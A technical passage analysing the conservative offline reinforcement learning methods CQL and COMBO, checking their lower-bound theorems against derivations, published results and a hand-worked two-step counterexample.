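The left side is the average penalty that m would receive, divided by α, and the right side is the most that the mismatch between π and m can reduce it. Since the largest ratio is never below 1, the divergence must be at least ε. If two actions are equally common in the data and m picks them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, then ε can be at most about 0.009, so π's probability for each action must be within one percentage point of m's.

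Kumar and colleagues describe this condition as slow policy change, and give it as their reason for training the policy with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-function's usual rate. The inequality, however, concerns the distance between the policy and the soft maximum of the current Q-function. A slowly trained policy can fall behind a Q-function that changes quickly, which makes ε larger. Training the policy slowly helps only if the Q-function has become stable enough for the policy to catch up.

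The preprint by Kumar and colleagues states Theorem 3.3 for every state and any variant of CQL. The conference version restricts it to dataset states and CQL(H).

The practical method also sets α without computing a threshold. For the robot-control tasks, it adjusts α automatically. It raises α when the soft maximum exceeds the average Q-value of recorded actions by more than a chosen margin τ, and lowers it towards zero when the difference is smaller. The results depended heavily on τ. At τ = 2, α sometimes reached the millions and Q-values fell to around −1,000,000. At τ = 10, Q-values on some of the tasks with human demonstrations rose above 1,000,000. Kumar and colleagues chose τ = 5 for the tasks with human demonstrations and τ = 10 for the simpler locomotion tasks, based on the predicted Q-values on the dataset rather than the error bounds in the theorems.

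### Shared parameters

The derivations so far treat the Q-function as a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the per-state theorem to Q-functions that are linear in a set of features, but their bound then covers only the average over dataset states. As an intermediate step in the proof, they also claim that the penalised fit never gives any state a higher value than the unpenalised fit does, but a small example contradicts this.

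Suppose a dataset contains two equally common states, each with two equally common actions, and every action ends the episode with reward 0. The Q-function can depend on the action but not on the state. The policy π picks the first action with probability 0.4 in state X and probability 1 in state Y. Minimising Equation 2 gives the first action a value of −0.4α and the second 0.4α, in both states. The learned value of X is 0.4 × (−0.4α) + 0.6 × 0.4α = 0.08α, which is above the true value of 0, and the learned value of Y is −0.4α. The average, −0.16α, is a lower bound, but X is overestimated for every α, and increasing α makes the overestimate larger. The penalty in Y changes the Q-values in X because the two states share parameters.

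For neural networks, which share parameters in a more complicated way, Kumar and colleagues use a linear approximation to a single gradient step and obtain the same kind of averaged bound. They leave a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work.

### Widening the gap between recorded and penalised actions

Theorem 3.4 concerns the ordering of actions. The penalty in Equation 2 averages zero under π_b, but under m it averages α times the divergence of m from π_b. The update therefore lowers the Q-values of the penalised actions relative to those of the recorded ones. For a large enough α, the learned difference between the average Q-values under π_b and m exceeds the true difference. Kumar and colleagues call the update "gap-expanding". The threshold for α again has the divergence in its denominator.

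This property can keep a policy near the data even when the lower bound fails, since adding the same number to every Q-value would break the bound but leave the gap unchanged. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) likewise traces CQL's pessimism to how much higher a Q-function's values are for out-of-sample actions than for recorded ones. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kumar and colleagues compared the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions with the Q-value of the recorded action. The former was generally lower under CQL but higher under BEAR, a method that keeps the policy close to the data without penalising Q-values.

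### Predicted and true values

Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with the returns the trained policies obtained on three hopper datasets from the D4RL benchmark. The data in hopper-medium came from a single policy, and each of the other two datasets combined data from several policies. In the table, a negative difference means the prediction was too low.

| Dataset | Predicted minus true, CQL(H) | Predicted minus true, Equation 1 | Average return, CQL(H) | Average return, Equation 1 |
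|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | 3,628.4 | 3,610.3 |
| hopper-mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | 1,563.2 | 864.6 |
| hopper-medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | 1,866.1 | 1,028.4 |

All six predictions are too low, and Equation 1's are much lower, as the theory implies. The other methods overestimated on every dataset. BEAR's predictions were 4.32 to 1,399.46 too high, and those from taking the minimum over 2 to 20 separately trained Q-functions were thousands to trillions too high. This is good evidence that CQL's penalty prevents runaway overestimation on these tasks.

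The size of the difference between the two versions is harder to interpret. In the tabular setting, with γ = 0.99 and episodes that never end, the difference would be 100α if both versions used the same α and policy. But each version trained its own policy here, and the paper does not list the values of α that the automatic adjustment reached.

A tighter estimate also does not always produce a much better policy. On hopper-medium-expert, Equation 1's prediction was more than three times as far below the true value as CQL(H)'s, yet the returns differed by less than 1%. On the other two datasets, CQL(H)'s returns were about 80% higher. A constant shift in the Q-values cannot explain that difference, so the cause must be something the constant-shift argument leaves out, such as the neural network, the adjustment of α or the ending of episodes. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and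 Equation 1's extra penalty at every step makes falling early look less harmful.

The comparison does not test Theorem 3.2's claim about individual states. Each prediction averages V̂(s) over the states in the dataset, so underestimates in some states can hide overestimates in others. Kumar and colleagues also do not specify whether the true returns start from those same states. Testing the per-state bound would require restarting the simulator from individual dataset states, running the policy many times from each, and comparing each average return with the learned value of that state.

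## COMBO: a bound averaged over starting states

CQL lowers Q-values only in states in the dataset. Yu and colleagues argue that learning from those states alone can make a method too cautious, because a policy may do well in states just outside the data. COMBO also trains on simulated experience from a learned model of the environment, and it lowers Q-values on that experience. The resulting lower bound holds only for the average value over starting states.

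### Training on real and simulated steps

The earlier methods MOPO and MOReL also train policies in a learned model, and they reduce the reward where the model seems uncertain. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that both have a lower bound on the policy's true value. Those bounds need a reliable estimate of the model's error. On two simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues found that MOPO's uncertainty measure, the largest variance that any model in an ensemble predicts, predicted the true error poorly. COMBO doesn't need such an estimate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) attributes its conservatism to CQL's regulariser.

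The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a model to the dataset that predicts the next state and the reward. Yu and colleagues train seven neural networks, keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions, and pick one of the five at random during simulation.
2. Start from states in the dataset, follow a rollout policy in the model for a few steps, and store the simulated transitions. These simulated episodes are called rollouts.
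3. Update the Q-function on batches in which a fraction f of the transitions is real and 1 − f is simulated. The loss pushes Q-values down on the rollouts and up on the recorded data.
4. Move the policy towards actions with higher Q-values, then return to step 2.

### The penalty

Let ρ(s,a) be the occupancy of π in the learned model when episodes start from μ0, and let d(s,a) be the pair's share of the dataset. The analysis assumes that the rollouts follow π, so the training batches have the distribution

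d_f(s,a) = f d(s,a) + (1 − f) ρ(s,a)

The Q-function minimises

α (E_ρ[Q(s,a)] − E_d[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_{d_f}[(Q(s,a) − T(s,a))²]

where T is again the backup target. In a table, each pair contributes α(ρ − d)Q + ½ d_f (Q − T)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

Q̂_new(s,a) = T(s,a) − α [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

COMBO's penalty depends on the weight of the state, which cancels in CQL's. A state-action pair gets a bonus whenever it makes up a larger share of the data than of the rollouts, even if π takes that action in that state with the same probability as the behaviour policy.

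The mixture in the denominator also limits the penalty, whereas CQL's penalty has no upper limit. COMBO's penalty ranges from −α/f (a bonus) for a pair that occurs only in the data to α/(1 − f) for a pair that occurs only in the rollouts. At f = 0.5, the range is −2α to 2α.

### The interpolation lemma

Yu and colleagues base their bound on the average of this penalty over the rollouts. Divided by α, it is

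ν(f) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

COMBO states in its interpolation lemma that ν(f) is never negative, grows with f when ρ is fixed, and is zero only if f = 0 or ρ = d.

The sign follows from a short rearrangement. Since ρ − d_f = f(ρ − d), for any f above 0

ν(f) = (1/f) [Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a)²/d_f(s,a) − 1]

The bracketed term is the chi-squared divergence of ρ from d_f, so ν(f) is never negative. It is zero only when ρ = d_f, which for f > 0 means ρ = d. The penalty has the same form as CQL's, but with distributions over state-action pairs instead of actions, and α/f instead of α.

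Yu and colleagues prove the lemma by differentiating with respect to f:

dν/df = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)]² / d_f(s,a)²

No term is negative, so ν never falls as f rises. At f = 0 the mixture is ρ itself. If the rollouts reach every recorded pair, ν is then the sum of ρ − d over all pairs, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The lemma's claim about f = 0 needs this condition, because if the rollouts miss some pairs, ν approaches the missed share of the data as f approaches 0. The average is still non-negative in that case. At f = 1, ν is the chi-squared divergence of ρ from d.

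*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes f as a setting for how conservative the estimate should be. It adds that the two penalty terms should balance when simulated data are indistinguishable from real data (ρ = d).

### From the lemma to the bound

Proposition 4.1 states that, for a large enough α, the learned value averaged over μ0 and π's actions is at most the true average. The proof applies the penalty-to-gap identity inside the learned model. Let Δ(s,a) be the backup computed from the data minus the backup computed from the model, both applied to Q̂. The target is then the model's backup plus fΔ. If J_M(π) is the value of π in the learned model, the identity gives

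J_M(π) − Ĵ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) [α ν(f) − f Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) Δ(s,a)]

The lemma fits here because of how COMBO chooses ρ. Starting from μ0 and accumulating penalties along π's path in the model weights each pair by ρ, and the lemma shows that the penalty's average under exactly those weights is non-negative. Replacing the model's value with the true one gives the condition for the bound:

α ν(f) ≥ f Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) Δ(s,a) + (1 − γ) [J_M(π) − J(π)]

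If ν(f) is positive, a large enough α satisfies this, provided that the learned values stay bounded.

The proof simplifies the target by giving the data's backup the same weight f at every state-action pair. Minimising the loss instead gives it weight f d(s,a)/d_f(s,a), the proportion of the pair's training samples that are real. This weight is 1 for pairs in the dataset that the rollouts never visit and 0 for pairs that the dataset lacks. The proof also works with the correct weights, and they improve the bound, because with a fixed f the proof has to assign an artificial sample count to pairs missing from the dataset, and these pairs then add a large sampling error.

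The introduction to the COMBO paper overstates the result by saying that the learned Q-function is a lower bound on the true one for any policy, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeats this. COMBO's appendix contains an inequality for every state-action pair, but its penalty term can have either sign, so a larger α may raise the estimate at some pairs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* more accurately describes a bound on the policy's value that involves the policy's value in the model and the model's errors.

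COMBO's bound has a different structure from the one proved by Chen and colleagues, whose method penalises state values directly. Their theorem uses the same state distribution for the penalty and for the average in the bound. COMBO penalises Q-values under ρ but averages the bound over μ0, and its proof depends on ρ being the occupancy that μ0 produces. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call COMBO's bound a special case of their own, with μ0 as the chosen state distribution.

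### Where model error enters

Let ε_s be the average size of the sampling error in the data's backups, and ε_m the average size of the error in the model's backups, both weighted by ρ. The difference Δ contains both errors, and J_M(π) − J(π) contains the model's error again. Bounding each part separately, as Yu and colleagues do, gives the sufficient condition

α ≥ [f ε_s + (1 + f) ε_m] / ν(f)

Proposition 4.1 also claims that when either error is small, a small α is enough with a suitable f, but the proof does not establish this.

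Suppose first that data are unlimited, so that ε_s = 0, and set f = 1 to avoid the model's backups. The condition still contains 2ε_m. This is not just a loose bound, because the model also determines where the penalty falls. With exact backups and f = 1, the gap is

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = (α/(1 − γ)) [Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) ρ(s,a)/d(s,a) − 1]

where d^π is the true occupancy of π. If the model predicts correctly where π goes, then ρ = d^π and the lemma makes the bracket non-negative. If the model sends the rollouts to the wrong states, the bracket can be negative. The value at the start is then too high for every positive α, and raising α makes it worse.

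Suppose the model is nearly perfect and f is small. The sampling error in the condition shrinks in proportion to f, but so does the penalty, because ν(f) is about f times the chi-squared divergence of d from ρ when f is near 0. The α needed to offset the sampling error therefore approaches a constant instead of zero, while the α needed to offset any remaining model error grows like 1/f. At f = 0, if the rollouts reach every recorded pair, the learned value at the start equals J_M(π) for every α, so the penalty is unnecessary if the model is accurate and cannot correct the model if it is even slightly too optimistic.

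### Overestimated dataset states

In Remark 1, Yu and colleagues contrast this bound with CQL's, which holds at every dataset state when there is no sampling error. They write that COMBO can overestimate the value of a state that is frequent in the data but rare in the rollouts. To support this, they average the penalty over the data instead of the rollouts, report that the result is negative, and conclude that COMBO overestimates the value of at least some dataset states.

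The data average has a simple relation to ν. Under the mixture d_f, the penalty averages zero, because multiplying it by d_f leaves α(ρ − d), which sums to zero. The averages over the data and over the rollouts must therefore offset each other:

data average = −α ((1 − f)/f) ν(f)

For f strictly between 0 and 1, this is negative unless ρ = d. At f = 1, it is zero if the data cover every pair in the rollouts, so the strict inequality in Remark 1 fails there.

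A negative data average does not show that any state's value is too high, partly because it weights actions by the behaviour policy, while V̂(s) weights them by π. In CQL, the penalty averages zero under the behaviour policy in every state, as Kumar and colleagues note, yet its average under π is never negative. In a problem with a single state, COMBO's average penalty under π is αν(f), which is positive whenever the two policies differ and f is above 0, although the data average is negative for f below 1.

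The relevant quantity is the penalty averaged over π's actions in each state. At f = 1 it equals

p̄(s) = α [(ρ(s)/d(s)) (1 + χ²(s)) − 1]

where ρ(s) and d(s) are the state's shares of the rollouts and the data, and χ²(s) is CQL's divergence between π and the behaviour policy. If a state's share of the data is three times its share of the rollouts, its target goes up only if χ²(s) is below 2. For any f, Jensen's inequality shows that p̄(s) is non-negative in every state with ρ(s) ≥ d(s). Being more frequent in the data is thus necessary for a raised state target, but not sufficient.

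The other reason is that a state's value also depends on penalties in later states, which can outweigh an increase in that state's own backup target.

The conclusion of Remark 1 is nevertheless correct in some problems. Suppose the rollouts never reach a group of dataset states, and π, once inside the group, takes recorded actions and never leaves. Every pair on its path then has a bonus of α/f. With exact backups and episodes that never end, the value of each of these states is too high by α/(f(1 − γ)), which is 200α at f = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. At f = 1, the overestimate is still 100α, even though the data average is zero. CQL would keep the values of these states at or below the true ones. If the model is accurate, no episode starting from μ0 reaches the group, so the expected-value bound can still hold.

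Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DOMAIN*, tried to recover a per-state bound for this kind of penalty. Their method penalises simulated pairs more heavily where the model seems less accurate. Their theorem gives the bound if each state's share of the penalised distribution exceeds its share of the data and the coefficient is large enough. But both sets of shares sum to one, so the first condition cannot hold in every state. It can hold in a subset of states, and the bound then follows for any state from which π never leaves that subset. Liu and colleagues say that their method may overestimate the values of states that are frequent in the data.

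### Whether COMBO is less conservative than CQL

Proposition 4.2 compares the average learned values of the two methods over dataset states, with π choosing the actions. It states that COMBO's average is at least as high as CQL's if

E_{s∼ρ, a∼π}[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] ≤ E_{s∼d, a∼π}[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)]

The average of π/π_b over π's actions is 1 + χ²(s), so this condition means that π is, on average, no further from the behaviour policy in rollout states than in dataset states.

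Yu and colleagues set f = 1 in the proof and omit other values because the resulting condition is hard to interpret. They then write CQL's learned Q-function as the true Q-function minus a single penalty, α(π/π_b − 1). For both methods, they leave out the matrix (I − γP^π)⁻¹ that appears in CQL's theorem, so the proof compares the penalties from one backup.

Including the later steps changes the comparison. Let w(s) be the occupancy of π when episodes begin in states drawn from the dataset. With exact backups, CQL's average learned value minus COMBO's is

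(α/(1 − γ)) Σₛ w(s) (1 + χ²(s)) [ρ(s)/d(s) − 1]

Replacing w with d in this sum gives the published condition. But w puts more weight on the states that π tends to visit, and these are often the states where ρ(s)/d(s) is above 1 and COMBO's penalty is larger than CQL's.

Suppose that χ²(s) has the same value c in every state. The published condition then holds with equality, so COMBO's average should be at least as high as CQL's. If γ is close to 1 and π settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts, w is close to ρ, and the difference is approximately

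(α/(1 − γ)) (1 + c) [Σₛ ρ(s)²/d(s) − 1]

This is positive whenever the rollouts and the data visit states with different frequencies. COMBO's average is then lower than CQL's, and Proposition 4.2 is false as stated. *DOMAIN* concludes that its method is less conservative than COMBO, also by subtracting the penalties of a single backup.

Yu and colleagues expect their condition to hold in practice because rollouts should mostly visit states outside the dataset, which leaves the dataset states with little penalty. This reasoning does not apply when f = 1, because the squared error then covers only recorded pairs, so the penalty can lower the values of simulated pairs without limit.

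A better argument applies when f is below 1. The penalty at any state-action pair is at most α/(1 − f), so with exact backups and an accurate model, COMBO lowers the value at the start by at most α/((1 − f)(1 − γ)). CQL lowers it by α/(1 − γ) times the average of χ²(s) along π's path. If π always takes an action that the behaviour policy took 10% of the time, χ²(s) is 9 in every state. At f = 0.5 and the same α, COMBO's reduction is then less than a quarter of CQL's. When π stays close to the behaviour policy, this argument doesn't show which method is more conservative.

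### What the implementation penalises

The proofs assume that ρ is the full occupancy of π in the model, starting from μ0. In the experiments, rollouts start from dataset states and last one step on walker2d and sawyer-door-close, five on hopper and halfcheetah, and 25 on ant-angle. The resulting state frequencies differ from the occupancy the proofs assume, so the step from the lemma to the expected-value bound no longer holds exactly. As in CQL(H), the penalised actions come from a soft maximum over the current Q-values rather than from π.

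On most tasks the implementation also penalises dataset states. It draws the penalised states from the mixture d_f, which Yu and colleagues found more stable. This brings the penalty closer to CQL's. Consider a dataset state that the rollouts never reach, and let π supply the penalised actions for simplicity. Under the analysed penalty, each recorded action there gets a bonus of α/f. Under the implemented one, the average penalty is

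p̄(s) = α [χ²(s) + 1 − 1/f]

At f = 0.5 this is α(χ²(s) − 1), so the state's target goes up only if χ²(s) is below 1. At f = 0.8 the cut-off is 0.25, and at f = 1 the formula is the same as CQL's.

The choice of penalised states can determine whether training works. On the walker2d-medium dataset, drawing them only from the rollouts, as in the analysis, gave a normalised score of 1.8, while drawing them from the mixture gave 81.9. On hopper-medium, using the rollouts alone gave the higher score, 97.2 compared with 56.0 for the mixture.

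For some tasks, including hopper and ant-angle, Yu and colleagues generate the rollouts with uniformly random actions instead of π. The training mixture then no longer combines d with ρ, so the interpolation lemma does not apply. The average penalty under ρ can then be negative. For example, it is about −0.10α with two state-action pairs, ρ = (0.6, 0.4), d = (0.4, 0.6), f = 0.5 and rollouts that reach only the first pair.

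Yu and colleagues choose the coefficient α by trying a few values between 0.5 and 5 and keeping the one with the lowest difference between the average Q-values of penalised and recorded pairs. They don't use the theorem's threshold here either. This rule needs no trials in the real environment. On walker2d-medium it gave α = 5, which scored 81.9, compared with 1.9 for α = 0.5. On halfcheetah-medium it gave α = 0.5, which scored 54.2, compared with 40.8 for α = 5.

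### Returns in the 2021 experiments

The main experiments test whether a method can learn a task other than the one the data-collecting policies were trained for. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from a simulated robot learning to run, and the rewards are relabeled so that the new task is to jump as high as possible. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot that learned to run forward must run at an angle of 30 degrees. In sawyer-door-close, a robot arm must close a door, using data from policies trained to open it.

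The table gives average returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the third. CQL+MBPO combines CQL's penalty on dataset states with MBPO, an earlier method for training on simulated transitions. Its results come from a separate comparison in the same paper, where COMBO's averages differ slightly from those shown here.

| Task | Best episode in the data | COMBO | CQL | MOPO | CQL+MBPO |
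|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | 1,808.6 | 5,308.7 | 741.1 | 4,016.6 | 4,053.4 |
| ant-angle | 2,311.9 | 2,776.9 | 2,473.4 | 2,530.9 | 809.2 |
| sawyer-door-close | 100% | 98.3% | 36.7% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

COMBO did better than CQL on all three tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. Yu and colleagues attribute this to less conservative values, but judging by the other columns, much of the gain seems to come from having a model. Adding simulated data to CQL closed about 70% of the gap to COMBO on halfcheetah-jump. But the same addition made CQL much worse on ant-angle, so simulated data alone do not explain COMBO's results.

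Yu and colleagues conclude from the comparison with CQL+MBPO that the choice of which states to penalise is crucial. The result on sawyer-door-close is hard to explain by that choice. Rollouts on this task last one step, so every simulated transition begins in a dataset state. If the penalty applies to the states where transitions begin, as the loss suggests, both methods penalise dataset states on this task.

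On the twelve standard D4RL locomotion datasets, COMBO's scores were at least as high as the published CQL scores. The scores were equal on walker2d-random and almost equal on hopper-medium-expert, where COMBO scored 111.1 and CQL 111.0. The largest difference was on hopper-medium-replay, where COMBO scored 89.5 and CQL 48.6.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) compares COMBO with RAMBO, a method that gradually makes the learned model more pessimistic. On a small test problem, COMBO's updates created local maxima in the Q-function that lasted throughout training, and the policy could get stuck at them. RAMBO's values started out optimistic and gradually became pessimistic, and its policies performed better overall.

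None of these returns tests Proposition 4.1, because a policy can earn a high or low return whether or not its learned value satisfies the bound. A test would compare the average learned value over starting states with the average discounted return from those states, but the COMBO experiments report only returns, success rates and the values of the penalty term.

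## A two-step example worked under all three penalties

The three penalties are easiest to compare on a problem small enough to solve by hand. The calculations below apply the update rules from Kumar et al. and Yu et al. to an example that appears in neither paper.

### The problem

Every episode starts in state S0. Action L leads to state X and action R leads to state Y, both with zero reward. X and Y have one action each, which ends the episode with a reward of 4 from X or 6 from Y. Rewards are not discounted, and returns stay finite because every episode lasts exactly two steps.

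The behaviour policy π_b picks L with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2, so most of the data come from L, the worse action. The target policy π reverses these probabilities. Under π, the true values are 4 for X, 6 for Y, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6 for S0. Under π_b, the value of S0 is 4.4.

Both CQL equations use m = π. COMBO uses f = 1 and a learned model that is exactly right. With f = 1, the model's only effect is to determine how often the rollouts visit each state. Y appears four times as often in the rollouts as in the data, and X a quarter as often. The coefficient α is 1 unless stated otherwise.

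### Learned values without backup error

The penalties follow from the formulas of the two previous sections:

| State and action | CQL Equation 1: m/π_b | CQL Equation 2: m/π_b − 1 | COMBO: (ρ − d)/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, L | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| S0, R | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| X, only action | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Y, only action | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The learned values come from working backwards from the end of the episode. For COMBO, X gets 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 and Y gets 6 − 3 = 3. At S0, L then gets 4.75 + 0.75 = 5.5 and R gets 3 − 3 = 0. The state value of S0 is 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.1. The same steps give the other columns:

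| | True | CQL Equation 1 | CQL Equation 2 | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of S0 | 5.6 | 1.35 | 3.35 | 1.1 |
| Value of X | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Value of Y | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| L at S0 | 4 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| R at S0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Equation 1 underestimates the value of every action. Its estimates are 1 lower than Equation 2's at X and Y, where one step remains, and 2 lower at S0, where two steps remain.

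Equation 2 gives the exact values of X and Y, because π and π_b are identical in a state with only one action. It underestimates S0 by 2.25, the chi-squared divergence there, but overestimates L by 0.75. The problem is therefore a counterexample to the pairwise bound. It has three states and two actions, like the counterexample that Kumar and colleagues mention but don't write out.

*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found the same pattern with continuous actions in Pendulum, a simulated control task with a one-dimensional action. The target policy differed from the behaviour policy only in the initial state. In one case, the first actions in the data were spread evenly between −2 and 2, while the target policy's were close to 0. CQL's Q-values were too low near 0 and too high elsewhere, and both errors grew with α. (One sentence in the paper reverses these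 directions, but its plots and the rest of its discussion agree with the table above.) The paper calls this bias unnecessary because the data already contain the actions that the policy takes. The bias is unnecessary here too, since with exact backups α = 0 would give the right value everywhere.

COMBO overestimates X by 0.75, so the per-state bound fails, yet COMBO's value at S0 is the lowest of the three. Chen and colleagues describe COMBO as moving from individual state values to an expected value to improve performance. This weaker guarantee need not come with higher estimates, and here the estimate at S0 is low because COMBO penalises the same choice twice. It subtracts 3 when π takes R, because R is rare in the data, and another 3 when π arrives at Y, which is rare because R is.

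At S0, COMBO gives the same Q-values as Equation 2 with twice the coefficient. Halving COMBO's α to 0.5 raises its value at S0 to 3.35, which matches Equation 2 at α = 1. Comparing the two at equal α therefore partly measures their difference in scale.

The result also depends on f. At f = 0.5 the training mixture contains both actions equally often, so COMBO's penalties shrink to 1.2 for R and Y and −1.2 for L and X. COMBO's value at S0 is then 4.16, compared with 3.35 for Equation 2, although COMBO overestimates X by 1.2. COMBO gives a lower value at S0 than Equation 2 only when f is above about 0.72.

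### The ranking of L and R

R is worth 2 more than L, but all three sets of learned Q-values rank L higher because R's penalty is larger. Under either CQL equation, the penalties differ by 3.75α, which exceeds 2 when α is above 0.533. Under COMBO, the second penalty doubles this difference, so L ranks higher when α is above 0.267.

Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, criticise CQL for this kind of reversal. They write that it favours dataset actions even when the policy's own actions are better, and that this can be especially harmful when many recorded attempts failed. In two of their robot tasks, stacking cubes and putting a spoon into a bowl, about 80% of the offline data came from failed attempts. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, they followed the learned Q-function's gradient uphill from several sampled actions, and many paths led to recorded failures instead of successes.

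Choi and Xu call the preference uniform, but that is too strong for the tabular case. In this example, CQL still ranks the rare action R first when α is below 0.533, because R's reward advantage is larger than the difference in penalty. If that advantage were bigger, R would stay first at a larger α.

A reversed ranking also depends on the policy. The Q-values in the table are for π, which takes R 80% of the time. If training shifts probability towards L, the penalty on R shrinks. If the learner evaluates each new policy to convergence before changing it again, the two Q-values become equal when the policy takes R 52% of the time under either CQL equation, or 36% under COMBO. The true values of these policies are 5.04 and 4.72. Both are higher than the behaviour policy's 4.4, but a learner that started from π would end with a worse policy.

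### A check of Proposition 4.2

The condition in Proposition 4.2 compares rollout states with dataset states by the average of π/π_b over π's actions. This average equals 3.25 at S0 and 1 at X and Y. Half of all visits are to S0, in the rollouts as in the data, so both sides of the condition equal

0.5 × 3.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.125

The condition holds with equality, so by the proposition COMBO's average learned value over the dataset states should be at least as high as that of CQL with Equation 2. Using the data's state frequencies (0.5 for S0, 0.4 for X and 0.1 for Y), the averages are

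COMBO: 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 4.75 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.75

CQL: 0.5 × 3.35 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.875

The true average is 5. COMBO underestimates it by 2.25 and CQL by 1.125, so the proposition fails at f = 1, the only setting its proof covers.

The single-backup penalties that the published proof compares have the same average under the data's state frequencies. CQL's penalty is 2.25 at S0 and zero elsewhere, which averages 1.125. COMBO has the same penalty at S0, and its penalties at X and Y cancel, since 0.4 × (−0.75) + 0.1 × 3 = 0, so its average is also 1.125.

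The second backup carries the values of X and Y back to S0, where π weights them by 0.2 and 0.8 instead of the data's 0.8 and 0.2. Under π's weights, the penalties at X and Y no longer cancel but average 0.2 × (−0.75) + 0.8 × 3 = 2.25. Because S0 accounts for half the dataset, this lowers the average value over the dataset by a further 1.125.

At f = 0.5, COMBO's average over the dataset states is 4.64, which is higher than CQL's. So the conclusion Yu and colleagues wanted holds in this problem at a value of f that their proof doesn't cover.

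### An error at Y

Now suppose the recorded rewards at Y average 7 instead of 6, while everything else stays exact. Sampling noise could easily cause an error of this size. In 50 recorded episodes, the behaviour policy would reach Y about ten times. If single rewards there have a standard deviation of 3, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.95.

Without a penalty, the learned value of S0 would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.4, which is 0.8 too high. With a penalty it is

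- 6.4 − 4.25α under CQL Equation 1
- 6.4 − 2.25α under CQL Equation 2
- 6.4 − 4.5α under COMBO

Setting each expression equal to 5.6 gives the smallest α that bounds S0. The same calculation for the other two states completes the table:

| | S0 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL Equation 1 | 0.188 | any α | 1 |
| CQL Equation 2 | 0.356 | any α | no α |
| COMBO | 0.178 | no positive α | 0.333 |

Of the three, only Equation 1 can bound all the states, and it requires α = 1. That is more than five times the α needed to bound S0 alone, and it lowers the learned value of S0 to 2.15, less than half the true value. It also reverses the ranking of L and R, with 2.75 for L and 2 for R. At α = 0.188, where Equation 1 bounds S0 but not Y, R would still rank higher, with 6.06 against 3.76 for L.

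However, the reversal comes from setting m = π, which the pairwise bound doesn't require. With m = π_b, Equation 1 subtracts exactly α at every step. At α = 1, the Q-values at S0 are 2 for L and 5 for R, the value of S0 is 4.4, and every estimate is still at or below the truth. A uniform m gives 2.38 for L, 3.5 for R and 3.28 for the state. Both choices rank the actions correctly and keep the full guarantee, and they lose less accuracy than m = π does.

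Equation 2 bounds the value of S0 when α ≥ 0.356, but the learned value of Y stays at 7 for every α because π equals π_b there. Here Equation 2 gives only an expected-value bound, the same kind of guarantee as COMBO's, even though Kumar and colleagues designed it to bound the value of every dataset state.

COMBO can correct the overestimate at Y because it penalises states that appear more often in the rollouts than in the data. When α is at least 0.333, its value for Y is at most 6. But it also adds a bonus at X, which had no error before, and the resulting overestimate grows with α. At α = 0.178, the smallest α at which COMBO bounds S0, it overestimates both states that can follow S0, giving 4.13 for X and 6.47 for Y. Its value for S0 is still exactly 5.6, because the penalty on R at S0 offsets both overestimates.

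COMBO's threshold for S0 is half of Equation 2's because its penalty there is twice as strong, so half the coefficient has the same effect. With each method at its own threshold, both assign 5.93 to R and 4.27 to L at S0. Both still rank R above L, and both overestimate L. For choosing only the first action, either is better than Equation 1 with α = 1 and m = π, although Equation 1 has the strongest guarantee.

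### A check of Remark 1

In Remark 1, Yu and colleagues infer that state values are overestimated when the data-averaged penalty is negative. That average is zero in the two-step problem, yet COMBO overestimates X.

In a longer version of the problem, the average is negative, yet no state value is too high. X and Y now both lead to a fourth state, W, which has two final actions. The behaviour policy picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and π again reverses these probabilities. Here f = 0.9 and α = 1, the model is exact, and there is no backup error. The rewards can be anything, because they don't affect the gap between true and learned values.

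Each of the three steps has one branch that is common in the data and one that is rare. The training mixture gives the common branch a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 within its step, and the rare branch a weight of 0.26. The penalties are

common branch: (0.2 − 0.8)/0.74 = −0.81

rare branch: (0.8 − 0.2)/0.26 = 2.31

Averaged over the data, the penalty is 0.8 × (−0.81) + 0.2 × 2.31, or about −0.19. By the reasoning of Remark 1, COMBO should overestimate some state. Working backwards from W gives the actual gaps:

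| State | Penalty in the state's own backup, averaged over π | True value minus learned value |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| X | −0.81 | 0.87 |
| Y | 2.31 | 3.99 |
| S0 | 1.68 | 5.05 |

All four learned state values are too low. With exact backups the gaps are proportional to α, so this is true for every positive α.

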